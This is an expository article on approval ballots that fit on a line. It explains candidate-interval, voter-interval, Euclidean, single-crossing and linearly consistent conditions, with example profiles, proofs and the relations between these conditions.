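# When approval ballots fit on a line: interval conditions and what they change in voting

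## Approval ballots and the idea of a common line

An approval ballot is the set of candidates that a voter finds acceptable. The voter may mark one name, several, all of them or none, and in the simplest version the candidate with the most marks wins. A collection of ballots fits on a line if the candidates can be arranged in a row so that no voter rejects a candidate who stands between two they approve. For example, with politicians arranged from left to right, a left-wing voter might approve the first three and a centrist the middle two, but nobody would approve both extremes while rejecting the centre.

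Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, care about this pattern because it often makes ballots easier to work with. Some voting rules that take too long to compute for arbitrary ballots become fast to compute for these, and some guarantees of fair representation become provable. Whether real voters cast such ballots is a separate, empirical question.

### Ballots, profiles and committees

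Public elections in the United States rarely use approval ballots. According to Ballotpedia's *Approval voting*, St. Louis, Missouri, was the only city using them in March 2026, and Fargo, North Dakota, used them from 2020 to 2024. By November 2026, backers of a California initiative to use approval ballots in the state's non-presidential primaries had permission to collect signatures, according to Winger (2026), *California Initiative for Approval Voting*. They need 546,651 signatures. Approval ballots are more common outside elections for public office. Scientific societies often use them, as do cities that let residents choose how to spend part of the municipal budget, according to Lackner and Skowron (2022), *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*.

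Approval ballots are appealing because sorting candidates into two groups takes much less thought than ranking them all, but they convey less information. A voter cannot say that two candidates would work well together or that they should never serve together, and an unmarked name may mean either opposition or indifference.

Most of the theory assumes that voters have *dichotomous preferences*, meaning that each voter finds every candidate either acceptable or unacceptable and has no preference between candidates in the same group. Someone who approves a and b out of five candidates is then equally happy with either, and equally unhappy with the other three. This is a strong assumption, since a real voter may like a better than b and still approve both. It also has the odd consequence, which Elkind and Lackner (2015) note in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, that a voter who approves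 everybody has the same preference as one who approves nobody, because both are indifferent among all the candidates.

The *approval profile* is the list of all voters' approval sets. A matrix is a convenient way to write it, with one row per voter, one column per candidate, and a 1 where the voter approves the candidate and a 0 where she does not. The sum of a column is that candidate's number of approvals. Reordering the rows or columns does not change the election, and much of the theory uses this fact.

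A *committee* is a set of exactly k elected candidates, where k is fixed before the vote. Parliaments, boards of trustees and shortlists of finalists are all committees. Lackner and Skowron give an example of how much changes when k exceeds one. Of 100 voters, 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. For a single seat, a, b and c tie with 66 approvals each, so any of them is a reasonable choice. For three seats, there are at least three defensible committees. The committee {a,b,c} has the most approvals but leaves 34 voters with no approved member. The committee {a,d,e} gives every voter one approved member. The committee {a,b,d} gives about two thirds of the voters two thirds of the seats and leaves only one voter with no approved member.

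These ballots fit the row a, b, c, d, e perfectly, so a fit on a line does not by itself settle which committee is fair. It may, however, make a chosen standard easier to meet or to compute. Finding a single approval winner only requires adding up the votes, but there are more than ten billion ways to choose 10 members from 50 candidates, and for many attractive rules no known general method avoids something close to a search through them.

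### The older idea, for rankings

The idea of a common line entered voting theory through ranked ballots, not approval ballots. On a ranked ballot, each voter orders all the alternatives from best to worst. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle with such ballots. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another one.

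In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more alternatives, under any non-trivial voting rule, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. From 1989, computer scientists showed that several respected rules for rankings, such as those of Charles Dodgson and John Kemeny, are NP-hard to evaluate, meaning that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) reviews this history and describes the common response, which was to look for natural restrictions on voters' preferences that remove the paradoxes and make the computations easier. Three such restrictions matter for approval ballots.

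The economist Duncan Black proposed single-peaked rankings in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a row so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less and less as she moves away from it in either direction. For example, if the alternatives are income tax rates of 20, 40 and 70 per cent, a voter who most wants 20 should put 40 second and 70 last. Condorcet's three rankings cannot be single-peaked, because only the two alternatives at the ends of the row can come last in anyone's ranking, and in his example a, b and c each come last once.

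Black's condition removes both of the older problems. If the number of voters is odd and they are ordered along the line by their favourite alternatives, the middle voter's favourite beats every other alternative in a majority vote. The middle voter and everyone to her right prefer it to any alternative further left, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to alternatives further right. If the alternatives are tax rates, a voter who wants a lower rate than the winner can change the result only by claiming to want a higher rate than the winner, which moves the result further from what she wants.

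Rankings are **single-crossing** if the voters, rather than the alternatives, can be placed in a row so that, for any two alternatives, all the voters who prefer the first are on one side and all who prefer the second are on the other. For example, four voters ordered from poorest to richest might rank a low, a middle and a high tax rate as follows: the poorest high, middle, low; the next middle, high, low; the next middle, low, high; and the richest low, middle, high. For each pair of rates, the preference switches only once along the row.

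In **one-dimensional Euclidean rankings**, voters and alternatives are points on a line, and each voter ranks the alternatives by distance from her own point. If the alternatives sit at 0, 4 and 10, a voter at 3 ranks them 4, 0, 10, and a voter at 8 ranks them 10, 4, 0. Such rankings are always both single-peaked and single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters and six alternatives where the rankings have both properties but are not Euclidean. This is possible because distances impose constraints that the orders of the voters and alternatives alone do not capture.

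Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, imagine a voter with a single-peaked ranking who approves candidates from the top down until they fall below some threshold. Suppose the candidates stand in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and she ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1, 5. Depending on where she stops, she approves {3}, {3,4}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,3,4} or everyone, and each of these sets is an unbroken block of the order. In an election dominated by one issue, this means she approves every candidate whose position falls within the range she is comfortable with.

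However, the ballot {2,3,4} does not show that 3 was the voter's favourite, so an argument that starts from the middle voter's favourite cannot be used. Approval ballots also cannot produce majority cycles, so avoiding them is no longer a reason to assume a line. The case for the line has to rest on other things, mainly committee elections.

### Two small profiles

An *axis* is a left-to-right order of the candidates. Reversing it makes no difference to which ballots fit, because neighbours remain neighbours. Two small examples show what it means for ballots to fit an axis and how they can fail to fit.

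In the first, which may be called the staircase profile, four voters approve {a,b}, {b,c}, {b,c,d} and {d,e}.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has its 1s together, so the profile fits the axis a b c d e. If the columns were ordered d b e a c, the ballots would be the same, but voter 1's row would be 0 1 0 1 0, with its 1s separated. A profile therefore fits a line if *some* order of the columns puts the 1s together in every row.

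These ballots fit only one axis and its mirror image. Voter 1's ballot requires a to be next to b, and voter 2's requires c to be next to b, so b lies between a and c. Voter 3 approves b, c and d, which must therefore be consecutive. Since a is on the other side of b, d must come right after c. Voter 4's ballot then puts e after d. We can work out this order without being told which candidates are on the left. But if each voter approves a single candidate, the ballots fit every axis, so we learn nothing from the fit about how the candidates relate to one another.

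In the staircase profile, each candidate's supporters, shown in the columns, are also consecutive when the voters are ordered from 1 to 4.

The second example, the triangle profile, has three voters and three candidates.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Elkind and Lackner use the ballots ab, ac and bc as a standard example of preferences that fit no axis. Each approved pair would have to be neighbours, but three places in a row have only two neighbouring pairs, so the voter who approves the two outer candidates skips the one in the middle. Reordering the voters does not help either, because each candidate has a different pair of supporters, and those three pairs would also have to be neighbours.

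If any one of the three ballots is removed, the other two fit on a line. Adding candidates or voters cannot make all three fit. A new candidate placed between a and b, whom voter 1 does not approve, only opens another gap. Even among thousands of ballots, three voters who split over some three candidates in this way rule out every axis, whatever else they approve and however everyone else votes. A large real election may therefore fail to fit a line exactly because of a handful of people. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that even in a society that cares about one issue above all, some mavericks will vote on another, and they call the single-peaked case a "widely studied but extreme model".

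### Where the idea came from

The condition on approval ballots has two origins, one in the study of judgments and one in the study of elections. The first goes back to List (2002), *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, published in a journal in 2003. List wrote about courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he did a certain thing and had a contractual duty not to do it. One judge accepts both claims, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects liability. List proved that this contradiction cannot arise if the judges can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority's verdicts are then the same as those of the middle judge.

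Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, loosened this requirement, so that the people who accept a proposition need only be next to one another on the line. They also considered ordering the propositions instead of the people, so that each person accepts an unbroken stretch of propositions. Their example is a set of claims about emissions and hurricanes, ordered from most pessimistic to most optimistic, where a pessimist, a moderate and an optimist each accept a different stretch. If candidates replace the propositions, a table of accepted claims becomes an approval profile. Dietrich and List say that people who fit on such a line share a "meta-agreement" about which dimension is at stake, though they may disagree completely about where on it the right answer lies.

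Faliszewski and colleagues defined single-peaked approval ballots in a 2009 paper (journal version 2011) and used them to study how hard it is to rig an election. They believed they were the first to examine elections of this type, but said they would not be surprised to learn of a predecessor in so large a literature. Dietrich and List already had the same mathematical condition, applied to propositions rather than elections, in a paper first dated November 2007.

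Elkind and Lackner then listed thirteen ways of making "one-dimensional" precise for approval ballots and worked out which imply which. They named the two central ones *candidate interval*, where the candidates can be ordered so that every ballot approves a consecutive block of them, and *voter interval*, where the voters can be ordered so that every candidate's supporters form a consecutive block. Recent papers still use both. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) treats them as special cases of a broader model on the real line, and *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) justifies them on the grounds that people tend to approve similar options.

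Researchers have since studied what these conditions imply and how often ballots meet them. On the first question, they have proved, for example, that every profile of a given shape has a committee meeting some standard of fairness, and they have designed algorithms with bounds on their running time. They have also found counterexamples, often barely larger than the triangle profile, which show that some hoped-for theorems are false. On the second question, they simulate elections or take real ballots and look for an axis. When none exists, they can measure how far the profile is from fitting, for instance by counting the candidates they would have to delete before the remaining ballots fit. This quantity also appears in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026).

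## The conditions and how they relate

In a matrix with voters as rows and candidates as columns, candidate interval (CI) means unbroken 1s in every row, and voter interval (VI) means unbroken 1s in every column. Exchanging the rows and columns swaps the two conditions, so a proof about one usually yields a proof about the other.

Further conditions exist because "one-dimensional" can mean that the candidates have an order, that the voters have one, or that both have positions on a line where the distance between them matters. Most of the conditions below come from Elkind and Lackner, and two broader ones are more recent.

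For example, the residents of a village along a single road might vote on where to put a new clinic, with the proposed sites as the candidates. The conditions differ in what decides whether a villager approves a site.

### Blocks of candidates and blocks of voters

A profile satisfies candidate interval (CI) if the candidates can be ordered so that each voter approves a consecutive set of them, and voter interval (VI) if the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's approvers are consecutive. Neither condition implies the other, though some profiles, such as the staircase profile, satisfy both.

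Matrices are written here as lists of rows separated by slashes, so the triangle profile becomes 110 / 101 / 011. The ballots {a,b,c}, {a}, {b} and {c}, or 111 / 100 / 010 / 001, satisfy CI on any axis, since a single candidate is always an interval and {a,b,c} is the whole axis. They fail VI because the first voter would need three neighbours, and a voter in a line can have at most two. The first voter shares approval of a with only the second voter, of b with only the third, and of c with only the fourth, so VI would require the first voter to be next to each of them.

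Transposing the same matrix gives the ballots {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}, or 1100 / 1010 / 1001. These satisfy VI in the order given, but they fail CI because a would have to be next to b, c and d at once.

Two stricter conditions require every block to touch an end of the order. A profile satisfies *candidate extremal interval* (CEI) if the candidates can be ordered so that every ballot is an initial or final stretch of that order. If the candidates are speed limits, for example, each voter approves everything up to some maximum or everything from some minimum upwards. The ballots {a,b}, {a}, {c} and {b,c} satisfy CEI with the order a, b, c, where they form the rows 110, 100, 001 and 011.

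A profile satisfies *voter extremal interval* (VEI) if the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's supporters form an initial or final stretch. A candidate may then appeal to the left, the right or everybody, but cannot appeal to the centre alone. For example, the ballots {a,b}, {a,d} and {c,d} satisfy VEI. With the columns in the order b, a, d, c, they form the matrix 1100 / 0110 / 0011, where the 1s in each column are consecutive and touch the top or bottom.

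These two conditions are also independent. In the VEI example, the only axis that fits, apart from its mirror image, is b, a, d, c. The ballot {a,d} is in the middle of that axis, so CEI fails. In the CEI example, the only voter order that satisfies VI, again apart from its mirror image, is {a}, {a,b}, {b,c}, {c}. Candidate b's supporters are the two voters in the middle, so VEI fails.

*Partition profiles* are simpler still. The candidates are divided into separate groups, each voter approves exactly one whole group, and every group has at least one voter. This happens when voters approve everyone on their own party's list and nobody else. An example is {a,b}, {c} and {d,e}, or 11000 / 00100 / 00011 in matrix form. With two parties, the profile satisfies both CEI and VEI. With three, it satisfies neither, because one party has to be in the middle of the ordering.

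### One condition with four descriptions

Under the *dichotomous Euclidean* condition (DE), voters and candidates are points on a line, and each voter i approves exactly the candidates within a distance r_i of her. For example, each villager might choose her own maximum distance and approve every site that close to her house.

Two more conditions start from rankings. Suppose each voter ranks all the candidates and approves some top part of the ranking, so every approved candidate comes above every rejected one. The ballot doesn't show how the voter orders the approved candidates. The profile is *possibly single-peaked* if single-peaked rankings could have produced the ballots, and *possibly Euclidean* if one-dimensional Euclidean rankings could have.

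Elkind and Lackner proved that CI, DE, possibly single-peaked and possibly Euclidean are all the same condition. The proof goes in steps.

Every CI profile is also DE, because the candidates can sit at the points 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order of the axis. A voter who approves the block from position s to position t then stands at (s+t)/2 with a radius of (t−s)/2, so her range runs exactly from s to t. In the staircase profile, the voter who approves {b,c,d} stands at 3 with a radius of 1, and the voter who approves {d,e} stands at 4.5 with a radius of 0.5. A voter who approves nobody can stand far from every candidate with a radius of zero.

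Conversely, DE implies CI. The candidates within a given distance of a point are consecutive, so the left-to-right order of the candidates is a suitable axis.

To show that CI implies possibly Euclidean, we keep the same placement and rank the candidates by distance from each voter. Rankings allow no ties, but the voter at 3 is equally far from b at 2 and d at 4, so we move every voter a quarter of a unit to the right. Two candidates at whole-number positions tie only for a voter at a whole or half number, and no voter is at one after the move. Each voter's approved candidates still rank first, because the furthest of them is at most (t−s)/2 + 1/4 away and her nearest rejected candidate is at least (t−s)/2 + 3/4 away. For example, the voter who approves {b,c,d} moves to 3.25 and ranks the candidates c, d, b, e, a.

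Euclidean rankings are always single-peaked, so a possibly Euclidean profile is possibly single-peaked. A possibly single-peaked profile in turn satisfies CI. To see why, suppose a voter with a single-peaked ranking approves x and z but rejects y, who stands between them. She then ranks y below both. But if her favourite is y or stands on x's side of y, she must rank y above z, because going from y to z takes her further from her favourite. If her favourite stands on z's side, she must rank y above x for the same reason. Both cases are contradictions, so her ballot has no gap, and the four descriptions are equivalent.

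Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots*, call it surprising that the single-peaked and Euclidean conditions are equivalent for approval ballots. For full rankings, the Euclidean condition is strictly narrower. The difference disappears with approval ballots because a ballot shows only where a voter stops approving, and DE lets each voter choose her own stopping distance.

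Because the radius is free, the distances between candidates also carry no information. In the staircase profile, candidate e can move from 5 to 500. The voter who approves {d,e} then stands at 252 with a radius of 248 and still approves exactly d and e. Any spacing works as long as the candidates stay in the same order, so DE restricts ballots no more than CI does.

### One radius for everybody

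If all the villagers are willing to travel equally far, their profile is *dichotomous uniformly Euclidean* (DUE). This means that voters and candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter approves exactly the candidates within a radius r, which is the same for all voters.

The staircase profile passes this stricter test. With a radius of 10, a, b, c, d and e can go at 0, 15, 25, 33 and 45, and the four voters at 6, 20, 25 and 39. The third voter's range, for example, is 15 to 35, which includes b, c and d but not a or e.

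DUE implies CI for the same reason DE does. It also implies VI, because a candidate's supporters are exactly the voters within distance r of her, and these are consecutive. The implication of VI needs the shared radius. When radii differ, a villager far away with a car may approve a site that a villager next door to it, who can barely walk, rejects.

CI and VI together do not guarantee DUE. Elkind and Lackner give the counterexample {a,b,c}, {b,c,d}, {b} and {c}. With the voters in the order {b}, {a,b,c}, {b,c,d}, {c} and the candidates in alphabetical order, the matrix is 0100 / 1110 / 0111 / 0010, and the 1s are consecutive in every row and column.

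No shared radius r works for these ballots. The ballots {a,b,c} and {b,c,d} force b and c into the middle, with a and d at the ends. The ballots treat b and c alike, so we can assume the order is a, b, c, d. The voter who approves only b has an interval of width 2r that contains b but neither a nor c, so a and c are more than 2r apart. The voter who approves {a,b,c} has an interval of the same width that contains both a and c, so they are at most 2r apart, which is a contradiction.

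The 2015 text prints r in two places where the proof needs 2r. Two candidates whom the same voter approves can be up to 2r apart, one on each side of her. With 2r in both places, the proof is sound. The result is similar to one for rankings, where a profile can be both single-peaked and single-crossing without being Euclidean.

The three conditions that require blocks at the ends or separate parties all imply DUE. For CEI, the m candidates can be placed at 1 to m, with a shared radius of m. A voter who approves the first t candidates stands at t−m, to the left of all the candidates, and her radius extends exactly to t. A voter who approves everyone from position s onwards stands at s+m, to the right of all the candidates. In the example {a,b}, {a}, {c}, {b,c}, with a, b and c at 1, 2 and 3, the radius is 3 and the voters stand at −1, −2, 6 and 5.

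Distance is symmetric, so the same construction with voters and candidates exchanged shows that VEI implies DUE. Partition profiles are also DUE, because each party's candidates and voters can be placed at one point, with the points far apart. The converses fail because the staircase profile is DUE but is not a partition profile, CEI or VEI. The ballot {b,c} is in the middle of the only candidate orders that fit, and the supporters of c are in the middle of the only voter orders that fit.

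### Conditions borrowed from single-crossing rankings

Preferences are single-crossing if the preference between any two candidates switches at most once along a row of voters. Approval ballots complicate this idea because a voter may approve both candidates or neither, which leaves them tied on that ballot. Elkind and colleagues describe three ways to handle such ties.

The strictest condition is *weakly single-crossing*. It requires an ordering of the voters in which, for every pair of candidates, those who approve only the first are followed by those who approve both or neither, and then by those who approve only the second. The ballots {a,b}, {b} and {b,c}, or 110, 010 and 011, meet the condition in that order.

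This condition allows at most three distinct preferences in the electorate. Let u be the first voter's ballot and w the last voter's. The candidates fall into four groups: those in both ballots, those only in u, those only in w, and those in neither. The first and last voters both treat any two candidates from the same group alike. The voters who treat them alike are consecutive, so everyone in between does too. Every ballot therefore approves either all of a group or none of it.

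If at least one candidate is in both u and w and at least one is in neither, the voters at both ends prefer the candidates in both ballots to those in neither, so every voter does. A ballot can then vary only in whether it includes the group of candidates only in u and the group only in w, so it must be u, w, their overlap, or their union.

The overlap and the union of u and w cannot both occur as ballots different from u and w. If the overlap voter comes before the union voter, the first voter and the union voter both treat a candidate in u and w the same as a candidate only in u. The overlap voter, who is between them, prefers the candidate in both, so the voters who treat the two candidates alike are not consecutive. If the union voter comes before the overlap voter, the same problem arises with a candidate only in w, because the union voter and the last voter treat that candidate the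 same as one in both, while the overlap voter between them does not. A similar argument works when one of the four groups is empty.

The limit applies to preferences, not ballots, because a blank ballot and a full one express the same preference. Any election in which voters express four different preferences violates the condition, so the condition is of little practical use. It implies DUE, and therefore CI and VI. With a few side conditions, it also implies the extremal versions. For instance, a weakly single-crossing profile without blank ballots satisfies VEI, but the profile consisting of {a,b}, a blank ballot and {b,c} is weakly single-crossing and violates VEI.

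The other two versions are much looser. A profile is *seemingly single-crossing* if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of candidates, those who approve only the first all come before those who approve only the second, or all come after them. Voters who approve both or neither can be anywhere in the order. A profile is *possibly single-crossing* (PSC) if the ballots could have come from single-crossing rankings, with each voter approving a top part of her ranking.

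A PSC profile is always seemingly single-crossing, because if the ballots alone show a switch from a to b and back to a, the rankings behind them must show it too. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer report from earlier work that the converse is true for approval ballots. Given a suitable order of the voters, one can always break the ties within each ballot to obtain single-crossing rankings. They add that the converse can fail for voters whose preferences leave some candidates incomparable.

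The triangle profile, which fits no axis, is PSC. Elkind and Lackner complete its ballots {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} to the rankings a b c, c a b and c b a. In this order, the preference between a and b switches once, after the second voter, and the preferences between a and c and between b and c each switch once, after the first voter. Any order of the three voters would work with suitable rankings. For each pair of candidates, one voter approves both and can rank them either way, and the other two disagree, so the preference has to switch only once.

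A profile is not PSC if it contains three voters, none of whom can be placed between the other two. For example, suppose each of the triangle's three voters also approves a candidate whom the other two reject, so that the ballots are {a,b,x}, {a,c,y} and {b,c,z}. The first two voters approve a and reject z, while the third approves z and rejects a, so the third voter cannot be between them. Likewise, b and y show that the second voter cannot be between the other two, and c and x show the same for the first. Any ordering must place one of the three between the others, so the profile is not PSC.

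### Giving the candidates a width

So far a candidate has been a single point or a place in an order. The clinic could also send nurses out along the road, further from some sites than from others. A villager would then approve a site if the stretch she is willing to travel overlaps the stretch the site serves. This is the *voter-candidate interval* condition (VCI), in which every voter and every candidate has an interval on the line, and a voter approves a candidate exactly when their intervals overlap.

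CI is the special case of VCI in which each candidate's interval is a single point, and VI is the special case in which each voter's interval is a single point. VCI also includes profiles that satisfy neither CI nor VI, such as the matrix 11100 / 10010 / 10001 / 01000 / 00100, whose ballots are {a,b,c}, {a,d}, {a,e}, {b} and {c}. CI fails because candidate a must be next to both d and e, so a, b and c cannot be consecutive. VI fails because the first voter must be next to the fourth, who also approves b, and the fifth, who also approves c, so a's three supporters cannot be consecutive.

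Overlapping intervals can represent this profile. The first voter's interval runs from 0 to 10, and candidate a's runs from −10 to 0. The second voter and d are at the point −10, the third voter and e at −5, the fourth voter and b at 3, and the fifth voter and c at 7.

The other broad condition came from work on fair representation. In *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains*, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) defined *linearly consistent* (LC) profiles to cover both CI and VI. A profile is LC if its voters and candidates can be placed in one shared order such that, if voter i comes before voter j, candidate a comes before candidate b, i approves b, and j approves a, then i also approves a.

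LC depends only on the order of the voters among themselves and the order of the candidates among themselves. It requires that, when the matrix's rows and columns are in those orders, no 0 has both a 1 to its right and a 1 below it. The staircase matrix satisfies this without reordering. The ballots {a,b} and {a,c} form the matrix 110 / 101, which also satisfies it, because the 0 in the top row has no entry to its right and the 0 in the bottom row has no entry below it.

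Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) give a more natural equivalent of this definition in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*. They prove that a profile is LC exactly when every voter and every candidate can be assigned an interval such that a voter approves a candidate if and only if the candidate's interval lies *inside* the voter's. In VCI, the two intervals only need to overlap. Under LC, a voter accepts a candidate only if everything the candidate might stand for falls within the range she tolerates.

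The village example also illustrates containment. Suppose each site lies at the end of its own side lane off the main road, and a villager approves a site if the trip along the road and up the lane is no longer than she is willing to travel. If x is her position, r her limit, y the position of the turning and s the length of the lane, she approves when the distance from x to y is at most r − s. This is the same as requiring the interval from y − s to y + s to lie inside the interval from x − r to x + r.

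The proof of the equivalence starts from an LC profile with n voters, with voters and candidates numbered in their LC orders. Voter i's interval runs from i to n plus the number of the last candidate she approves. Candidate c's interval runs from the number of c's last supporter to n plus c.

The candidate's interval lies inside the voter's exactly when i is no later than c's last supporter and c is no later than the last candidate i approves. Both conditions hold if i approves c. Conversely, if both hold, i must approve c. Otherwise i would approve a later candidate and a later voter would approve c, giving a 0 with a 1 to its right and a 1 below it, which LC forbids.

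For the other direction, order the voters by the left ends of their intervals and the candidates by their right ends. Suppose i comes before j, a before b, i approves b and j approves a. Then i's interval starts no later than j's, which starts no later than a's. And a's interval ends no later than b's, which ends no later than i's. So a's interval lies inside i's, and i approves a.

### Why LC is strictly broader than VCI

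Researchers in social choice had used both VCI and LC without knowing how they were related. Avramidis and colleagues showed that every VCI profile is LC, but some LC profiles are not VCI.

The first half follows from the distance formulas. Under VCI, a voter at x with radius r approves a candidate at y with radius s when their distance is at most r + s. Let K be a number larger than every candidate's radius, and give each voter the new radius r + K and each candidate the new radius K − s. The difference between the new radii is r + s, so containment with the new radii produces the same ballots as overlap with the old ones. Das and Paul (2022), in *Signed interval graphs and bigraphs*, start from overlapping intervals, also allow "negative" intervals, whose left end lies to the right of their right end, and obtain the class that LC describes.

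For the second half, Avramidis and colleagues give an example with seven voters and seven candidates. The table shows an interval from the construction above next to each name.

| | a (3–8) | b (5–9) | c (6–10) | d (7–11) | e (7–12) | f (4–13) | g (7–14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (1–10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (2–12) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 (3–13) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
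| Voter 4 (4–14) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 5 (5–14) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 6 (6–11) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 7 (7–14) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each 1 in the matrix marks a candidate whose interval lies inside the voter's, so the profile is LC. Avramidis and colleagues show that overlapping intervals cannot produce this profile by labeling the zeros of the matrix, a method adapted from a 1989 proof about directed graphs.

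Suppose each voter and each candidate has an interval on a line, and a voter approves exactly the candidates whose intervals overlap hers. Then a voter's interval lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the interval of any candidate she rejects. Suppose also that voter v approves candidate p and rejects q, while voter w approves q and rejects p. If both voters lay to the left of the candidates they reject, v would end before q begins, q would begin before w ends, w would end before p begins, and p would begin before v ends. This ordering is circular, so it is impossible. By the mirror argument, the voters cannot both lie to the right either. So one voter lies to the left of the candidate she rejects, and the other lies to the right of hers.

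Voter 1 rejects d. Since we can reflect the line, we can assume she lies to the left of d. Voters 4, 6 and 7 approve d, and comparing each with voter 1 shows that voter 4 lies to the right of a, voter 6 to the right of b, and voter 7 to the right of c. Voter 2 approves a and rejects f, while voter 4 does the opposite, so voter 2 lies to the left of f. Comparing voters 6 and 7 on c and e shows that voter 6 lies to the left of e. Comparing voters 3 and 7 on c and g shows that voter 3 lies to the left of g, and then comparing voters 3 and 5 on f and g shows that voter 5 lies to the right of f.

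Voter 6 ends before e begins. Voter 2 approves e, so e begins before voter 2 ends, and voter 2 ends before f begins. Voter 6 is therefore to the left of f. But voter 6 begins after b ends. Voter 5 approves b, so b ends after voter 5 begins, and voter 5 begins after f ends. Voter 6 is therefore to the right of f, which is impossible.

LC in turn implies PSC, as Pierczyński and Skowron observe. Suppose that, of two candidates a and b, the first of three voters in LC order approves only a, the second only b and the third only a. If a comes before b in the candidate order, the second and third voters break the LC rule, because the second approves b and the third approves a, but the second does not approve a. If b comes first, the first and second voters break it in the same way.

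The triangle profile shows that PSC is strictly broader. However the rows and columns of its matrix are ordered, each contains exactly one 0. To satisfy the narrower condition, every 0 must lie in the last column or the last row, because any other 0 has a 1 to its right and a 1 below it. The last column and last row together contain at most two of the three 0s, so no ordering satisfies the narrower condition.

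### A check against graph theory

Graph theorists have studied the same structures for decades. An approval profile can be drawn as a *bipartite graph*, with one group of dots for voters, another for candidates, and a line joining each voter to each candidate she approves. Avramidis and colleagues say that an equivalent definition of LC appeared in 1987 under the name "bipartite permutation graphs". This cannot be right, because those graphs correspond to DUE.

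Suppose voters are drawn along one side of a strip and candidates along the other, with a line for each approval. When two lines cross, a *strong ordering* requires both of the other possible lines between the same two voters and two candidates, while LC requires at least one of them. *Parikh Word Representability of Bipartite Permutation Graphs* (2018) recalls strong ordering as the test for bipartite permutation graphs. *Comparability and Cocomparability Bigraphs* (Hell, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the weaker rule for interval containment graphs, which agrees with the containment theorem above.

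Bipartite permutation graphs are linked to DUE through intervals of equal length. *Interval k-Graphs and Orders* (2016) gives many equivalent descriptions of these graphs, including one in which every dot has an interval of length one and a line joins a voter to a candidate exactly when their intervals meet. Two intervals of length r meet exactly when their midpoints are at most r apart, which is the definition of DUE. According to *The Upper Clique Transversal Problem* (2023), if every dot has at least one line, any strong ordering keeps both the rows and the columns unbroken, just as DUE implies CI and VI.

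LC and DUE are different conditions. The ballots {a,b,c}, {a}, {b} and {c} satisfy CI and therefore LC, but they fail VI, so they are not DUE. The names are easy to confuse because a permutation graph is the containment graph of a set of intervals, as *Permutation Bigraphs* notes, and LC is also about containment. But a permutation graph joins any two intervals when one contains the other, so in a bipartite one no voter's interval may contain another voter's, whereas LC allows this. None of the theorems by Avramidis and colleagues depends on the remark equating LC and DUE, and their later list of graph classes equivalent to LC is consistent with the rest of the literature.

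The table below lists the main inclusions. Each row gives a condition, a broader condition that it implies, and a profile that satisfies only the broader one.

| Condition | Implies | Profile that satisfies only the broader condition |
|---|---|---|
| CEI, VEI or partition | DUE | Staircase profile |
| DUE | CI and VI together | {a,b,c}, {b,c,d}, {b}, {c} |
| CI and VI together | CI | {a,b,c}, {a}, {b}, {c} |
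| CI and VI together | VI | {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d} |
| CI or VI | VCI | {a,b,c}, {a,d}, {a,e}, {b}, {c} |
| VCI | LC | The seven-by-seven profile |
| LC | PSC | {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c} |

DE, possibly single-peaked and possibly Euclidean share CI's place in the table.

### In what sense a profile lies on a line

If a set of ballots satisfies CI under some order of the candidates, an analyst may want to conclude that the candidates really are arranged in that order. Whether this is justified depends partly on whether other orders would also have worked.

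For the extremal conditions, the order is essentially unique. If a profile satisfies VEI and no two voters cast the same ballot, only one order of the voters works, apart from its mirror image. Elkind and Lackner prove this by contradiction. If two orders worked and were not mirror images, some three voters i, j and k would stand in the order i, j, k in one and j, i, k in the other, up to reversal and renaming.

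In both orders, each candidate's supporters among these three voters, if any, must be consecutive and include the first or last of the three. The first order rules out candidates whom only j approves and candidates whom only i and k approve. The second rules out candidates whom only i approves and candidates whom only j and k approve. Every remaining candidate is approved by both i and j or by neither, so i and j cast the same ballot, contrary to the assumption. The same proof with voters and candidates exchanged shows that the CEI axis is unique as long as no two candidates have the same supporters.

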